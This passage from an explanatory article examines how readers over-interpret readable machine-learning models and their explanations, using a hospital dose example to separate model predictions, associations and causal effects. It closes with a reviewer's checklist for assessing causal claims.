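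The explanation left out something the counsellors needed to know. A degree can help people find work even if graduates in the records stay unemployed for longer, perhaps because they wait for a suitable job. A counsellor who understood this could accept the prediction and still believe that education helps. Wan and colleagues recommend telling users about possible reasons for surprising associations.

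A conflict with prior beliefs can also help, as when the asthma rule surprised the pneumonia researchers. But they had time to look for a reason, whereas the counsellors had to assess each person at registration and never learned whether their earlier assessments were right.

### Do these results apply to models readable by design?

The participants advising Tom saw only statements about a model. The statement about the office plant could be equally true of a scoring system that gives a point for owning a plant, so the result probably also applies when someone explains a readable model with statements like this.

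It is less clear whether seeing the whole model would help. Someone who sees points for penthouses, skiing and expensive haircuts in the same table may realise that all three are signs of wealth. But Tešić and Hahn cite evidence that simpler explanations influence causal beliefs more, and readable models are usually simple.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on explanations of two readable models of disease risk, a logistic regression and a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. For example, one chart showed how important each feature was overall but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the correct response to a statement that higher insulin would raise the predicted risk was "cannot infer".

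| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the question |
|---|---|
| Plot of the prediction against two features | 85% |
| Feature importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanation couldn't settle. They did best with counterfactual explanations, but only 39% of them correctly chose "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. People who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

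Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easy to over-interpret. The comparison with counterfactual explanations supports this, but the comparison with the full model gives weaker support. In their main regression, people who saw the formula or tree were not significantly better at recognising its limits than people who saw a chart or plot. All the explanations were accurate, so the study shows that accuracy doesn't prevent over-interpretation. But participants answered questions about the model's predictions, not about what would happen in the world.

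Recent studies of readable models have the same limitation. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people learned to read the curves of a new kind of additive model and answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) found that people who worked out a model's decisions from weights often concentrated on the largest terms and estimated the total. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* warns that readable but confounded models can distort decisions, though it tested models rather than readers.

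The format of a readable model also affects how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as logical rules or as a score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the score had non-integer coefficients, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

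Technical training may not keep readers from misinterpreting a model either. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability Gone Bad* that 119 machine-learning practitioners spent much less time on a task and were 17% less accurate about the data and model when they had interpretability tools.

None of these studies included a question about what people would change in the world after reading a transparent model. A simple way to test this directly would be to show people a short scoring system, give half of them a note about correlation, and then ask everyone Tešić and Hahn's question about recommending a change.

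### Four levels of claim

Suppose an analyst at the World A hospital, where the drug works but sicker patients get more of it, writes, "Each extra dose prolongs the stay by half a day." The table shows what the analyst could write instead. The analyst could use the wording in the third row once the hospital records how ill patients are, and the wording in the last row after a trial.

| Claim | Wording | Support |
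|---|---|---|
| What the model computes | "For one more dose, the model predicts a stay half a day longer." | The formula |
| What is associated in these data | "In these records, patients who received one more dose stayed half a day longer on average." | The records |
| An effect under stated assumptions | "If illness on admission is the only common cause of dose and stay, and the stay doesn't influence the dose, one more dose shortens the stay by a day on average." | A causal diagram and an adjusted estimate |
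| An effect shown by experiment | "In a trial that set 320 patients' doses by coin toss, one more dose shortened the stay by a day on average (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7 days)." | Random assignment |

The association and the effect have opposite signs here, so the analyst can't turn a description of the association into a correct statement of the effect by changing the verb. Adding "may" doesn't help, because "one more dose may prolong the stay" still gives the effect the wrong sign.

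Readers may not notice such hedges anyway. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) cites research showing that general readers often struggle to tell hedged causal claims from statements of association. Naming the assumption, as the table does, is better because a reader who knows the hospital can then dispute it. The same paper used a language model to classify the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies and found causal claims in 31%. Some of those claims may be justified, since the count doesn't account for how the researchers adjusted for confounders.

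Research on neural networks has a similar problem with wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared 185 claims from interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take 53.5% of these claims as stronger causal claims than the methods support. The paper attributes this to a lack of shared terminology and doesn't conclude that the underlying results are unreliable.

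The word "predicted" belongs in chart titles and axis labels as well as in sentences about the model, because people often copy charts without the surrounding text. "Change in predicted stay" is a safer label than "effect of dose".

### A reviewer's audit

A reviewer can begin with the description of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the guide to methods that divide a prediction among its features, proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. It doesn't cover models readable by design, and its authors offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard, but several items are useful for such models too. A report should state:

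- which data the analyst used to train the model
- which output the numbers describe, such as log-odds or a probability
- how the analyst defined and grouped the features
- what each contribution is measured against, such as the average patient
- which known problems apply, such as correlated features.

The items about sampling and integration paths matter less when a reader can calculate each contribution directly from the formula.

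The guide also warns against treating a feature's contribution as the change from adding one more unit. In the hospital's model, a patient who received three doses more than average has a contribution of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 days, but one more dose adds only half a day to the prediction. If the model uses a curve instead of a straight line, the contribution and the change can even have opposite signs, because a point below the average may lie on a rising or falling stretch. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants made a similar mistake, using the sign and size of a feature's current contribution to decide which way to change it.

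The checklist doesn't require a causal question or an adjustment set, so a report can satisfy it without supporting any causal claim. To assess a causal claim, a reviewer needs answers to six more questions. The answers below are for the hospital's adjusted estimate that one more dose shortens the stay by a day.

1. Which intervention does the analyst mean? The hospital would give each patient one more dose on the day of admission and leave the rest of their care unchanged. "Better medication" would be too vague.
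2. Which causal diagram does the analyst assume? Illness affects both dose and stay, and dose affects stay. The reviewer should also ask why the diagram leaves out other arrows, such as one from stay to dose.
3. Which features have a defended causal reading? Only the dose does. Illness has a coefficient of 3 in the same regression, but interpreting that as an effect without a separate argument would be the Table 2 fallacy.
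4. What is unmeasured? The analyst should name likely causes. Frailty is one, because doctors may give frail patients fewer doses and frail patients may stay longer. This would make the drug look more helpful than it is.
5. How strong would a hidden cause have to be? By the formula for linear regression, frailty could explain away the whole effect if it accounted for about 62% of the remaining variance in both dose and stay.
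6. Which experiment would test the claim? The hospital could toss a coin to assign each patient one of two doses that differ by one. With about 160 patients in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-day effect.

If the analyst can't specify the intervention or defend the diagram, the reviewer should ask them to describe the result as an association. If a plausible hidden cause could be strong enough to explain the result, the analyst should state this next to the estimate, where someone deciding on doses will see it.
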